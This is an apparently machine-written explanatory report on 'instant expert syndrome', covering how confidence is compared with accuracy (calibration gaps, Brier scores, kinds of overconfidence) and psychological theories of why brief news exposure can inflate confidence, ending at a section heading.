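# Instant expert syndrome: confident opinions on topics just met in the news

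## What instant expert syndrome is, and how confidence is compared with accuracy

Instant expert syndrome is an informal name for holding a firm opinion on a subject one has just met in the news. Suppose a reader sees a headline at breakfast about protests in Kazakhstan, a country she could not have found on a map the day before. She reads the article, and half of another at lunch. That evening a friend remarks that the government will probably survive. She insists that it will fall within the month, that fuel prices are only a pretext for the protests, and that Europe should impose sanctions. She may be right on every point, but she had no view twelve hours earlier, and an article and a half is little basis for her certainty.

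In January 2022, when Kazakhstan was in the headlines, McBain (2022) guessed in *How Google makes you know less but think you know more* that thousands of new analysts of the country were logging on, and complained that each new story attracts its own crowd of strident commentators.

### A label from essays and columns

The label "instant expert syndrome" comes from commentary and is not an established scientific term. In IVN's *The "Instant Expert" Culture* (2013), a scholar of eighteenth-century political debate wrote that people with a phone and very little initiative can spend five minutes finding support for their biases and come away convinced of their own expertise. Austrew, writing for Dictionary.com, treats "instant expert" as ordinary English for the self-appointed authorities of social media. Gizmodo's *Do you suffer from answer syndrome* describes a similar condition, "answer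 syndrome", in which people who have skimmed many headlines feel qualified to answer anything. More recently, Schwartz's *When everyone is an expert, no one knows anything* (2026), an opinion piece for the conservative outlet Human Events, accuses Americans of confusing access to knowledge with understanding.

"Instant expert syndrome" is an informal name, not a medical diagnosis. Evil HR Lady's *Forget Imposter Syndrome, It's Expert Syndrome that Should Scare You* (2017) quotes the writer Laura Bergells admitting that she made up the term "Expert Syndrome" in a fit of pique. Bergells took it to be another name for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves most because they cannot see their errors. Part of that pattern may be a statistical artefact. The two ideas also differ, because the Dunning–Kruger claim compares weak performers with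 strong ones, whereas the complaint about instant experts concerns how one person's confidence changes within a day.

Conversable Economist's *The COVID Instant Experts* (2021) also applied the label to academics who moved into pandemic research from other fields. The post quotes John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford, who reported some 330,000 papers on COVID-19 by August 2021, from roughly a million authors. All 174 fields of science had contributed, with automobile engineering the last to do so. Ioannidis thought most of this work was poor. The counts don't measure how confident the newcomers were, though, and someone who publishes a weak paper with honest caveats is not an instant expert in the sense used here.

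Anecdotes about instant expert syndrome are limited as evidence because columnists choose which ones to tell. The Washington Examiner's *Admitting ignorance is bliss* describes relatives and strangers who were certain, based on the news, that detectives were botching a murder inquiry, and commentators who grew no humbler after police arrested a suspect. But none of these people wrote down a probability, the columnist had little reason to mention relatives without a theory, and the arrest does not settle whether the detectives made mistakes along the way. Testing whether brief exposure to a topic raises confidence faster than accuracy requires recording both.

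### Perceived knowledge, confidence and attitude strength

Recording people's opinions about the news takes some care, because they express at least three things at once. A reader's *perceived knowledge* is how much she says she knows about a whole topic, such as six out of ten for Kazakhstan. Her *confidence* is the probability she gives to a particular claim, such as 90% that Kazakhstan's government will fall within the month. Her *attitude strength* is how firmly she holds an evaluation, such as that Europe ought to impose sanctions.

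How much people think they know about a topic, how confident they are in a prediction about it, and how strongly they feel about it can differ. Someone may admit to knowing almost nothing about Kazakhstan and still be 90% sure that its government will fall. A diplomat who spent ten years there may rate her own knowledge very high and put the chance at 55%. Either of them may support sanctions passionately or not care about them.

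Of confidence, self-ratings and support for a policy, researchers can score only confidence directly. If people give a probability that a government will fall within the month, researchers can check whether it does. They can then subtract the share of such claims that come true from the stated probability, because both are in the same units. A self-rating of six out of ten has no such unit. Support for sanctions may have no correct answer, since two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whose interests should count for more.

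Researchers usually check perceived knowledge with a test. People who rate their knowledge highly and then do badly have an *illusion of knowledge*. Another method is to slip invented terms into a list and count how many of them people claim to recognise. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, gives "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" as examples. There is nothing to know about an invented term, so researchers don't have to decide how much knowledge is enough. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think*, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than other participants did, and were then more likely to claim familiarity with fake terms. An easy quiz teaches very little geography, so their perceived knowledge evidently rose without much change in their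 actual knowledge. This result doesn't measure calibration, however, because a self-rating is not a probability.

Opinions on contested public questions are harder to score for accuracy. One approach is to measure what people know instead of scoring their opinions. Brown (2026), in *When 1,173 US adults in a 2022 study could bet on beating*, describes an experiment in which participants took a science test and could bet money that their score would be above average. The people who disagreed most strongly with scientists overrated their own knowledge the most, and they earned less as a result. The betting is a good feature because it gave participants a financial reason not to overstate their knowledge. But the researchers scored people's beliefs about their own test results, and used the expert consensus to sort participants by opinion. The participants also did not need to have met the issues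 recently, and some may have held their views for decades.

Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) points out that if opinions are marked right or wrong according to what experts think, a measure of being right about controversies ends up looking much like a measure of agreeing with experts. Someone who defers to experts on every question would score near the top without having weighed any evidence. Such deference may be sensible, but the researcher set out to measure a different ability.

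A more modest option is to score only the checkable claims in an opinion. Support for sanctions, for instance, may rest partly on a forecast that mass arrests will still be going on in two months. A researcher can ask a supporter for the probability of that, then wait to see whether it happens.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A person shows good *calibration* when confidence matches accuracy: of the claims she holds at 80%, about 80% are true, and the same goes for every other level she uses. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, gives the procedure in three steps. Test people's knowledge, ask how sure they are of their answers, and compare the two. The simplest comparison is the *calibration gap*:

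gap = mean confidence − mean accuracy

People are overconfident when their confidence exceeds their accuracy. The Behavioural Insights Team, citing a 2000 review by Alba and Hutchinson, puts the average gap at 15 percentage points across several hundred studies, as when people are 70% confident and 55% correct. The gap was far larger in a study of more than 1,500 pneumonia diagnoses, also cited in the team's report, where doctors who said they were 80% sure were right about 20% of the time.

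The 15-point average comes from general knowledge questions, memory for events, predictions and judgments of one's own abilities, so it is best treated as a background level. A reader who is 15 points overconfident about Kazakhstan may be no more overconfident than people usually are, and the article and a half she read may not have contributed to it. The claim behind the label is that the gap *widens* after brief exposure. Testing this requires measuring readers both before and after they read, or comparing them with a group that did not read. Suppose she is 50% confident and right half the time before reading, then 80% confident and right 60% of the time afterward. She has learned something, but her gap has grown from zero to 20 points.

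Because the gap is a difference between two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers therefore also use a score that works claim by claim. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts; Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of grading forecasters that would not tempt them to play the system. In its modern form the *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

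B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and xᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and the scores in his paper are double their modern equivalents.

The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p. By her own lights her expected score is

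q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, but the term before it is zero if she states exactly the probability she believes. Stating a higher or lower one makes her expected score worse. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by using only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

### Ten claims from the news

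Let four readers judge the same ten claims from a day's coverage, six of which are true.

| Reader | Confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 90% on all ten | 30 points | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| Carla | 100% on two claims, both true; 50% on the other eight | 0 | 0.20 |
| Dina | 100% on two claims, both false; 50% on the other eight | 0 | 0.40 |

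Ana represents the instant expert described in the essays. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so her score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If she had said 50% for every claim, she would have scored 0.25. Ben's true claims add 0.16 each and his false ones add 0.36, so his score is 0.24.

Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he says 60% each time and 60% of his claims are true. But his confidence doesn't help anyone decide which reports to believe, because he gives the same answer for true and false ones. He lacks *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Carla has some of it, because the two claims she is sure of are true and she knows that she is guessing about the rest.

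Ben's counterpart in Brier's paper is a forecaster who can't tell rainy occasions from dry ones. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so such a forecaster does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. Brier still gave the constant forecaster credit for knowing how rainy a period would be overall. In the same way, Ben has learned something if he knows that claims of a certain kind hold up about six times in ten, though this doesn't help him judge any particular claim.

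Dina's answers show that a gap of zero does not establish calibration. She states the same probabilities as Carla, but every claim she was certain of is false, and six of the eight she rated at 50% are true. Her overconfidence on the first group cancels her underconfidence on the second, which brings the gap to zero. Her Brier score is worse than Ana's.

Conversely, a person can rank events well but give them the wrong probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained half the time. The order was right but the high probabilities were far too high, so Brier advised simply adjusting the scale. Ben's forecasts can't be fixed so easily. The Behavioural Insights Team's proposal to make calibration the main benchmark of everyday judgment therefore calls for some caution, because calibration alone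 rates Ben as highly as Carla. The team compares calibration to good form in weightlifting, which everyone can learn whatever weight they lift, and accepts that good forecasting requires more. That seems right as advice to people like Ana.

Ten claims are a small sample, especially when they all come from one story. If Ana's ten claims were independent and she were calibrated at 90%, she would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. But if all four false claims go back to one mistaken police statement, she has made one error that is counted four times. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argued in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who get no feedback should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. A study of news readers' calibration needs claims from many unrelated stories.

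### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

So far in this report, "overconfidence" has meant a positive calibration gap. Psychologists use the word for three different errors, which Moore and Healy illustrate with quizzes in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five questions out of ten right but got three. *Overplacement* is an error about her standing relative to others, such as thinking she came top of the class when half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted, about 64% dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement.

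Writers easily confuse overplacement with poor calibration. The Behavioural Insights Team's first example of poor calibration is a Swedish study in which 80–90% of people considered themselves above-average drivers. This is overplacement, because the drivers were not putting probabilities on claims. The team also calls the result statistically impossible, but Moore and Healy note that most people can be above the *average* if a few are very bad, though most cannot be above the median.

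In the standard test for overprecision, people estimate something such as the length of the Nile by giving a lower and an upper figure that they are 90% sure the truth lies between. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues add in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are aware of their lack of knowledge but do not know how to allow for it when they spread out their probabilities. If so, a person can sincerely say "I'm no expert" and then give a range that is much too narrow.

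Asking for confidence in each claim, as in the Ana example, doesn't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer means overrating both one's performance and the precision of one's knowledge. Moore and Healy suggest asking people how many answers they got right in the whole set instead. If Ana gives 90% to each claim but estimates her total as "six, perhaps seven", she has a fair idea of how she did, which suggests overprecision rather than overestimation.

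The distinction matters for the popular picture of the instant expert because overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. For example, someone might expect to score five on a quiz that turns out to be so hard that she and everyone else score two. She might then guess that she scored three and the others scored four, overestimating her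 own score by a point while placing herself below people who did equally well.

A foreign crisis that someone first heard about this morning is presumably a hard subject. Moore and Healy's account therefore predicts that the typical newcomer will overestimate how much of it she has right, but doubt that she knows more than other people. Opinion columns describe a different person, who dismisses the specialists. Such people exist, but to find out how common they are, researchers have to ask directly about overplacement, the belief that one knows more than others. A positive calibration gap is not evidence of it. A headline may also make a hard subject feel easy, which would make the prediction less clear.

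Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait, though the word "syndrome" might suggest it is. Li (2024) compared baseball forecasts, abstract reasoning puzzles and guesses at people's weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable from one task to another. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how people were asked. These results suggest that someone who badly overrates their grasp of Kazakhstan may still judge their understanding of a banking crisis realistically.

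## Theories of why a little information can produce a lot of confidence

A stable trait might explain why some people are surer of themselves than others, but not why the reader in the Kazakhstan example had no view at breakfast and was certain by the evening. Something about the article and a half, or what she did with it, must have raised her confidence. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same person. A rival view is that quick opinions are often harmless, because the reader has sensibly borrowed hers from someone better informed or is showing which side she is on without being very sure.

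### Coherent stories and unnoticed gaps

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people's confidence depends much more on how coherent their story is than on how much evidence supports it. He called this "what you see is all there is". For example, someone reading the news learns that fuel prices have jumped, crowds have filled the squares and a public building is on fire. She joins these facts into a story about a people rising against its rulers, which feels certain because nothing in it conflicts. She hasn't read about the army's loyalty, so she doesn't think of it and her confidence isn't lowered. Knowing little can even make her more confident, because a few facts are easier to fit together than many.

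Researchers who study shoppers call the failure to notice missing information *omission neglect*. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, describe two ways it happens, both of which lead people to form strong beliefs on weak evidence. People may overlook the missing information altogether, or fill it in with a guess that matches what they already know, as when a buyer assumes that a beautiful product also works well.

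In one experiment by Mantel and colleagues, 39 students read about an invented pen with four good features. They then rated those features and four others that the description had left out, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Students in a neutral mood gave the missing features an average of 5.1. Students who had first been put in a good mood gave them 4.3 and were less interested in buying the pen. The researchers think the cheerful students had noticed that information was missing, but the lower ratings could have other explanations. The researchers didn't measure confidence or accuracy, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test it on anything like the news.

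Experts notice gaps in their information more easily than newcomers do. A keen cyclist knows what she wants to find out about any bicycle and notices when something is missing, but someone new to the topic of Kazakhstan has no such list. People also notice a gap when they know that somebody else has the answer. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report on research for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 184 people could bet on whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow, or on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking the newspaper. Neither bet offered an obvious advantage, but 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Other people already knew yesterday's result, which presumably made participants more aware of their own ignorance.

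Once the reader has chosen a story, she may also defend it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) investigated whether people inflate their confidence by trying to justify the answer they have picked, focusing on evidence for it and disregarding evidence against it. Someone who does this will consider how well the news fits her own prediction but not how well it fits the alternative. Suppose she predicts that a government will fall, and crowds fill the squares in 90% of the crises that bring a government down and 80% of the crises that a government survives. The crowds fit her prediction very well, but they are only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. If she was 50% confident before seeing them, she should now be about 53% confident.

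Researchers could test Kahneman's account by giving one group a short article and another group the same article followed by a list of questions it leaves open, with no hint about the answers. Readers who had already allowed for these gaps would have no reason to change their minds. If the list did not change anyone's confidence, unnoticed gaps could not have been inflating it. Experiments on the illusion of information adequacy, the assumption that the information one has is enough to judge by, come close to this test.

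### Striking evidence and small samples

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012, reprinted from 1992) distinguishes the *strength* of evidence, meaning how extreme or striking it is, from its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is or how credible it is. In this theory, people form an impression based on strength and then adjust it too little for weight. A glowing letter of recommendation, for example, impresses them even when they know nothing about its writer. People should therefore be overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is plentiful but undramatic.

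A biased coin makes the idea precise. Suppose the coin favours one side by three to two, but nobody knows which side, so that the chance of heads is either 60% or 40%. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, after h heads and t tails:

odds = 1.5^(h − t)

Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1, that the coin favors heads, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 tosses also put heads three ahead, so the probability is the same. But three out of three looks decisive, while ten out of 17 looks like the result of a nearly fair coin. Griffin and Tversky found that people inferred too much from samples of three and five tosses, and too little from samples of nine, 17 and 33.

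They found a similar pattern when people predicted how they and someone they had met only briefly would play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. Tversky reports that participants were clearly overconfident about the other person's choices and slightly underconfident about their own. A short meeting can leave a vivid impression based on very little information, as a dramatic video from one square in Almaty might. Predicting a new acquaintance's choices is closer to what the instant expert does than judging coins is, although people's knowledge of themselves differs from their knowledge of strangers in more than amount.

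In *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report of the same project, Tversky (1992) adds that people base their confidence on the balance of arguments for and against, with too little regard for how much those arguments are worth. On this account, a reader who has seen three arguments for one side and none for the other would feel more confident than a specialist who has seen ten for and seven against.

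Later experiments have cast doubt on part of this. In most studies that resemble the coin experiment, people infer too *little* from the evidence, even with samples of three and five. Antoniou, Harrison, Lau and Read repeated the coin study in 2015 with fuller financial incentives and reproduced the original answers. After they allowed for participants' attitudes to risk, however, people turned out to have inferred too little from samples of every size. People could still be surer of three heads in three tosses than of ten in 17, and equal confidence in the two samples would refute the theory. But the theory explains instant expertise only if people are too sure of the small sample, and the evidence for that is weaker.

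Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler offer a newer explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021). They showed 500 people single clues of 16 different strengths, including much weaker ones than earlier researchers had used. People made too much of clues that warranted less than about 64% confidence, and too little of stronger ones. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people have only an imprecise sense of how informative a clue is, so they treat every clue as closer to medium strength than it is. The same pattern appeared in betting on more than 20,000 sports events, where prices moved too much early on, when each piece of news was weak evidence about the result, and too little near the end.

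People treated the weakest clues as if they were about twice as strong as they were, but doubling the strength of a very weak clue adds little confidence. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that a clue that warrants 55% confidence takes people to about 56%, and one that warrants 90% takes them to about 83%. Misreading one weak clue will therefore not take anyone from an even chance to near certainty. It also can't explain the coin example, since both samples warrant 77% confidence. To explain that, Augenblick and colleagues need another of their findings, which agrees with Griffin and Tversky's, that people react too little to the *number* of clues.

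### Reports that share a source

People can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a newspaper is three times as likely to report that a minister has fled if he has as if he hasn't (a likelihood ratio of 3). A reader who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, after one report, and to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%, after three independent reports. But if the second and third newspapers copied the first, she should stay at 75%. If she doesn't realise they copied it, she will be 21 points too confident, even if she judges the original report perfectly.

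Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, use correlational neglect, the mistake of treating related pieces of evidence as independent, to explain why some people hold more extreme political views than others. Their example is a woman who judges the national economy by how many of her neighbours are out of work. If her neighbours all lost their jobs because a local factory closed, she can learn little about the country from them. If she treats each neighbour as a separate piece of evidence, she will conclude that the whole economy is in terrible shape and support more drastic policies.

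In the model, each experience or report equals the true state of the world plus an error:

eₜ = x + εₜ

The errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with one another. Each citizen correctly judges how informative a single report is, but believes that the correlation is some lower number, ρᵢ. *Precision* is the reciprocal of variance, so a higher figure means a more exact estimate. The average of n reports has a true precision of κ, while the citizen believes it to be κᵢ:

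κ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

κᵢ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρᵢ)

Overconfidence in this model is the difference between κᵢ and κ. It also makes opinions more extreme. If a citizen starts from a neutral position of zero with precision τ, and her reports average e, she moves to κᵢe / (τ + κᵢ), which is further from zero the higher κᵢ is. The table below gives results for τ = 1 and e = 2 when the true correlation between reports is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.1.

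| Number of reports | True precision | Precision she believes | Warranted opinion | Her opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 1.32 | 1.77 |

However many reports she sees, the true precision never rises above 2, because they all share part of the same error, but the precision she believes in keeps rising towards 10. After one report she is not overconfident, because a single report has nothing to be correlated with. The model therefore fits someone who has followed a story across several channels all day better than someone who has read one article, unless the article quotes several people who got their information from the same place.

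In Ortoleva and Snowberg's model, when such a person meets someone who disagrees, she puts the disagreement down to the other person's bias because she believes her own information is very good. She therefore changes her mind less than she should, which resembles the complaint that instant experts don't listen.

Ortoleva and Snowberg tested the model with a 2010 survey of about 3,000 American adults. Respondents estimated the current unemployment and inflation rates, predicted both rates for a year later, and rated their confidence in each answer on a six-point scale. The researchers removed the part of each person's confidence that their accuracy could predict and treated the rest as overconfidence. They also built an index of media exposure from whether people got news from blogs, television, radio and newspapers.

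People with more media exposure were more overconfident. Each extra point on the media exposure index was associated with about 0.2 standard deviations more overconfidence, or 0.15 after controlling for age and economic circumstances. More overconfident people also held more extreme views, with each additional standard deviation of overconfidence associated with 0.12 to 0.28 standard deviations more ideological extremeness. Education and income did not predict overconfidence.

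These results fit the model but do not establish its mechanism. Nobody measured whether the respondents neglected correlations, although Ortoleva and Snowberg cite laboratory experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people did. The six-point scale also does not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. It shows only that some people were more confident than others whose answers were equally accurate. Overconfidence may also lead people to consume more news, as the model itself implies, because someone who thinks each report is independent will find the next one more valuable. Ortoleva and Snowberg therefore looked at age, since people accumulate experiences as they get older but do not choose their age. Overconfidence also rose with age, though older and younger people differ in many other ways.

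The survey also linked overconfidence with conservatism. In a follow-up, *Are conservatives overconfident?*, Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) concluded that conservatives and liberals seem to have been equally overconfident in 1980 and before, so the link is probably a feature of recent American politics.

A more direct test would give one group three separately researched articles, a second group three articles that visibly repeat one news agency's dispatch, and a third group only the dispatch. If the second group ended up no more confident than the third, correlational neglect could not explain the second group's overconfidence.

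### Familiar claims and easy recall

Repetition can make a claim more believable even when people aren't considering how many sources support it. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked college students to rate the truth of plausible statements on subjects they were unlikely to know anything about. The students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the other statements stayed level. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

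The effect of repetition on belief is usually explained by ease: a repeated statement is easier to read and understand than a new one. Readers sense this ease without recognising where it comes from, and take it as a sign that the statement is true. Eryn Newman and colleagues found in 2014 that people also trusted statements more when the speaker's name was easy to pronounce, which suggests that ease matters even without repetition. The explanation would be wrong if repetition raised belief just as much when it made a statement no easier to process.

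Repetition can make a claim more believable even to people who know better. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots, even when they could correctly name the kilt if asked. A reader who realises that three articles are copies of one another can avoid counting them as three separate pieces of evidence, but the claim may still seem truer because she has seen it three times.

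Hasher and her colleagues measured a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale, far from the certainty of an instant expert. Repetition made both true and false statements more believable, so whether it widens the calibration gap depends on how many of the claims people hear repeatedly are true. If most are, treating familiar claims as more believable is a reasonable rule.

By the evening, the reader can recall several names and events from Kazakhstan, and she may also mistake the ease of recalling them for knowledge of the whole subject. This would explain why the easy geography quiz described earlier made people rate their knowledge of geography more highly. One test would be to ask her again a month later, when the names will come to her more slowly. If her perceived knowledge depends on ease of recall, it should fall even if she can still pass the same quiz.

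People act on the feeling that they know a subject. In an experiment by Heath and Tversky, 55 students answered general knowledge questions, gave their confidence in each answer, and then chose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery with a chance of winning equal to that confidence. When students were less than about 50% confident, they usually chose the lottery. When they were at least 75% confident, those playing for money bet on their answers 55% of the time, and the others 69% of the time. Students were also most overconfident when their confidence was high, so the lottery would often have been the better bet. Heath and Tversky assumed that familiarity contributes to this sense of competence, but the experiment did not vary the students' familiarity with a subject.

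### Other people's knowledge

Much of what people think they know is in other people's heads. Most drivers couldn't explain how a gearbox works, but they know that mechanics can. The cognitive scientists Steven Sloman, Nathaniel Rabb and Philip Fernbach call this a *community of knowledge* and argue that people do not clearly track which parts of it are their own. When a newspaper reader sees a specialist explain a crisis, she mistakes being able to look up the explanation for understanding the crisis.

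Sloman and Rabb tested this in 2016 by telling people about invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher if they had heard that scientists understood the phenomenon than if they had heard that scientists did not. The difference disappeared when the scientists' explanation was secret. The theory predicts this, because secret knowledge isn't available to the community. But Sloman and Rabb measured perceived knowledge, not confidence in particular predictions.

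When people try to explain a topic, they may discover how little of the knowledge is their own. A writer in The Conversation tried to justify a belief that the death penalty doesn't deter crime, and found little beyond the consensus among peers, some intuition and vague memories of blog posts and newspaper articles. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something the illusion of explanatory depth, and have tried to reduce overconfidence by asking people for explanations.

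### Lacking the knowledge to notice mistakes

David Dunning, one of the two psychologists the Dunning–Kruger effect is named after, argues that people who know little about a subject also lack the means to see how little they know. To judge whether an argument about Kazakhstan's army is sound, a reader needs much the same knowledge as she would need to make a sound one herself. Without it, her mistakes look correct to her. In Patton and Dunning's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), the transcript of a lecture and conversation, Dunning illustrates this with about 1,100 medical trainees who estimated their marks after an exam. The lowest scorers received Ds and Fs but thought they had earned about a B, while the highest scorers slightly underestimated their marks.

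Critics argue that much of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose four students score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and all of them guess 70. The weakest student overestimates by 20 points and the strongest underestimates by 10, even though all four have the same insight into their own performance. Chance also contributes, because some of the lowest scorers were just unlucky. Dunning replies that critics overlook established ways to correct for statistical noise. These corrections can account for bad luck, but they don't by themselves show that the weakest students are worse at judging themselves, because the pattern could still come from all students guessing similar marks.

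*Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) explains the same pattern without assuming that unskilled people are especially bad at judging themselves. In the experiment, 410 people in Paris and Montreal solved anagrams at up to three levels of difficulty. After passing a level, they could take their winnings or risk part of them on the next. They estimated their chances of success before starting and again along the way. People were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones, and on average they became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

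Lévy-Garboua and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of their chances also imagine the opposite of the result they expect, and so move their estimates towards the middle. Someone who expects to fail, for example, thinks of how she might succeed and raises her estimate. This makes weak players overconfident about hard tasks and strong players underconfident about easy ones. Confidence that exceeds what someone has learned is very close to what commentators mean by instant expertise, but these players were judging their skill at a puzzle rather than claims about the world.

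Dunning's account of ignorance also doesn't fully explain instant expertise, because the reader knew even less before she saw the news, and she had no opinion then. Ignorance may explain why nothing checks her confidence, but something else has to produce it. Dunning argues that people are good at constructing plausible answers from whatever they know. He and his colleagues asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. Respondents were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% were right. The answer is winter, but most chose summer, since being nearer to a source of heat usually makes things warmer. Such a large gap between confidence and accuracy isn't typical, because the question invites this particular mistake. But the result shows how a piece of true knowledge can make a wrong answer feel right. The same process would explain the beginner's bubble, a rapid rise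 in overconfidence after a little experience with a new task.

If Dunning is right, people who learn more about a subject should become better at recognising their own mistakes in it. One of his own studies gives reason to doubt this. At the end of a university course on psychology and law, 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of legal concepts that the researchers had invented, far more than in a comparison class. The students had presumably learned a lot, but they were worse at recognising which concepts they had never met. Familiarity seems to explain this result better than ignorance does. But the study did not ask students to find errors in their own work. Evidence that training improved people's answers without helping them find their errors would count more directly against the theory.

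The essay in The Conversation argues instead that people who are confident and wrong are confident about everything. If so, teaching them more would not make them humbler. This might explain who becomes an instant expert, but not why they become one within a day.

### Opinions as borrowing or display

A quick opinion may be reasonable, contrary to the assumption behind all these mechanisms. Nobody has time to investigate every question in the news, and people who rely on a well-chosen source can do better than people who try to work everything out alone. Suppose there is a crisis in Central Asia, and a specialist on the region has been right about 85% of similar crises. A reader who spends five minutes finding out what the specialist thinks can reasonably hold the same view with 85% confidence, even though she understands little about the crisis herself.

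Political scientists have long made a similar argument about voters. In a 1994 study of several complicated California ballot measures on car insurance, Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed people. Party endorsements can similarly guide voters who broadly share a party's aims.

Borrowing differs from the mistake that Sloman and his colleagues describe, because a sensible borrower knows that the knowledge is someone else's. She might say that she is 85% sure the government will survive, but rate her own knowledge of Kazakhstan at two out of ten. Someone who has mistaken the specialist's knowledge for her own would give high figures for both. The borrower's confidence should also fall if she learns that the specialist has a poor record. If it doesn't, she was not relying on the specialist's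 judgment.

The weak point of this defence is how people choose their sources. According to the essay in The Conversation, people tend to follow those who are highly confident, although confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and the people they follow are probably borrowing their views from someone else. Several friends who agree may all have taken their view from one commentator. Someone who counts them as separate authorities is again treating reports that share a source as independent.

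A second defence is that people often state opinions more firmly than they believe them. They may repeat their party's position to show loyalty, as football supporters do when they say their team will win. People often support a view just because they hear that their own side holds it. Public commentators also have an incentive to stick to their views, since they can lose their audience by changing their minds. A person who says at dinner that the government will certainly fall may be expressing sympathy with the protesters, and might put the probability at 60% if money were at stake.

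Experiments that paid people for their answers lend this some support. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting to not knowing, sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. If display fully explained instant expertise, such payments should remove the overconfidence as well as the disagreement.

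There are reasons to think they would not. Ortoleva and Snowberg cite an earlier study in which strength of party identification had a correlation of 0.34 with confidence in incorrect opinions. That alone is weak evidence against display, because a loyal partisan could exaggerate her confidence in a survey. A 2011 survey provides stronger evidence. Ortoleva and Snowberg used it to measure overconfidence with questions unrelated to party politics, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth and the population of Spain, and people who were overconfident about these things also described themselves as more extreme politically. The paid students in Heath and Tversky's experiment were also overconfident on general knowledge questions, where they had no side to be loyal to. They were 60% confident on average but only 47% correct.

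## Laboratory experiments on partial information and first learning

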